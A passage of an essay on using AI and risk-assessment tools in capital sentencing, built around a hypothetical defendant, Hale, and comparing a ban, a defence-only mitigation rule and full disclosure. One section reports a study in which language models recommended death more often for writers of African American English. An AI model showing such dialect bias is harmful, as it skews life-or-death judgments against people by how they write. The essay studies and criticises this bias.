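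Risk tools also forecast the wrong event, since they estimate reoffending in the community. If the alternative to death is life without parole, Hale won't be in the community. The jury needs to know how likely he is to hurt someone in prison, over several decades, at ages when most people become less violent, and a high rearrest score is weak evidence of that.

Serious prison violence is also uncommon, so most people whom a tool flags will be false positives. In 2004 the Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, looked at 155 prisoners whom the prosecution's experts had called dangerous and reported that about 5% had gone on to commit a serious assault. Strict confinement probably prevented some violence, so the figure doesn't show how these men would have behaved if they had been free. It is still relevant to Hale, whose alternative to execution is also confinement.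 When a state executes the people it considers most dangerous, it also loses much of the evidence about whether it was right about them.

### Dialect and death sentences

Language models raise a different concern because they respond to how a person writes as well as to what the person did. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave several models short texts in either African American English or Standard American English, none of which mentioned race. The models had to choose between life in prison and death for the writer, who had supposedly committed first-degree murder. They chose death in about 28% of cases for the African American English texts and about 23% for the others.

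The models, which included GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, were old even then. The test also left out nearly everything that a capital sentencer would consider, so the percentages don't predict what any court would do and are best read as a record of those models. The method is still useful, because a check that only swaps names or deletes the defendant's race would have missed the effect. A tester could rewrite Hale's statement to the police in the other dialect, keeping the same meaning, and run both versions many times. Anyone who proposes to use a newer model in a capital case should have to publish the result for that model.

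### Three possible rules

A state could exclude AI from capital sentencing altogether. An execution is irreversible, and because juries deliberate in secret, nobody can measure how much a recommendation influenced the twelve jurors. The record that Reed's judge keeps wouldn't work for a jury, because jurors usually give no reasons for choosing death, and a provisional vote could harden their positions before they deliberate.

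A complete ban could rule out software that might catch mistakes people miss. *Preserving Precedent on Capital Mitigation* cites an estimate that about 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. A program that compared witness statements and found two that couldn't both be true would be useful, but a ban on "AI in capital cases" might forbid the defence to use it.

A narrower rule would allow AI only to look for mitigating evidence and for errors. Hale's lawyers could have an LLM search his 900 pages of school records and list, with page numbers, every passage that suggests abuse, illness or a head injury. A person would then check each passage. If the LLM missed the note on page 612, Hale would be no worse off than if nobody had used the LLM, as long as his lawyers still read the file themselves.

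Prosecutors could fairly say that an AI tool limited to adding reasons for mercy is one-sided, but so is the law of capital sentencing. The Georgia statute that the Supreme Court upheld in 1976 listed ten aggravating factors and no mitigating ones, so jurors needed a listed reason to impose death but could refuse it without one. *Preserving Precedent on Capital Mitigation* defends this asymmetry as a safeguard that deliberately errs on the side of life. The essay doesn't discuss AI, but its argument extends to such a tool.

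The search results would have to go to the defence, not straight to the jury. Otherwise a prosecutor could tell jurors that even a computer search had found no mitigating evidence for Hale, and the search would then serve as a recommendation of death. Both sides should have access to the error check, because a prosecutor who learns that a witness was wrong has a duty to act on it.

The most permissive rule would let both sides use AI advice, with full disclosure. It would treat the software like any other expert, and *Barefoot* suggests that the Supreme Court might accept it. *Gardner v. Florida* would at least rule out advice that the defence never saw. Disclosure helps with errors that a lawyer can find and explain, but it does much less about the relief a juror may feel when the software has also recommended death. Hale's lawyer could show the jury every input and cross-examine the vendor's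 engineer for a day, and a juror might still feel that relief.

The narrower rule seems the best of the three, because it lets AI help with records without recommending a sentence. It would need an exception in states where the jury must decide whether the defendant will be dangerous, since the defence may want to answer the prosecution's expert with statistics on how prisoners of Hale's age behave. Those statistics need not include a score for Hale, and without one, the jurors would still have to decide for themselves what to do with him.
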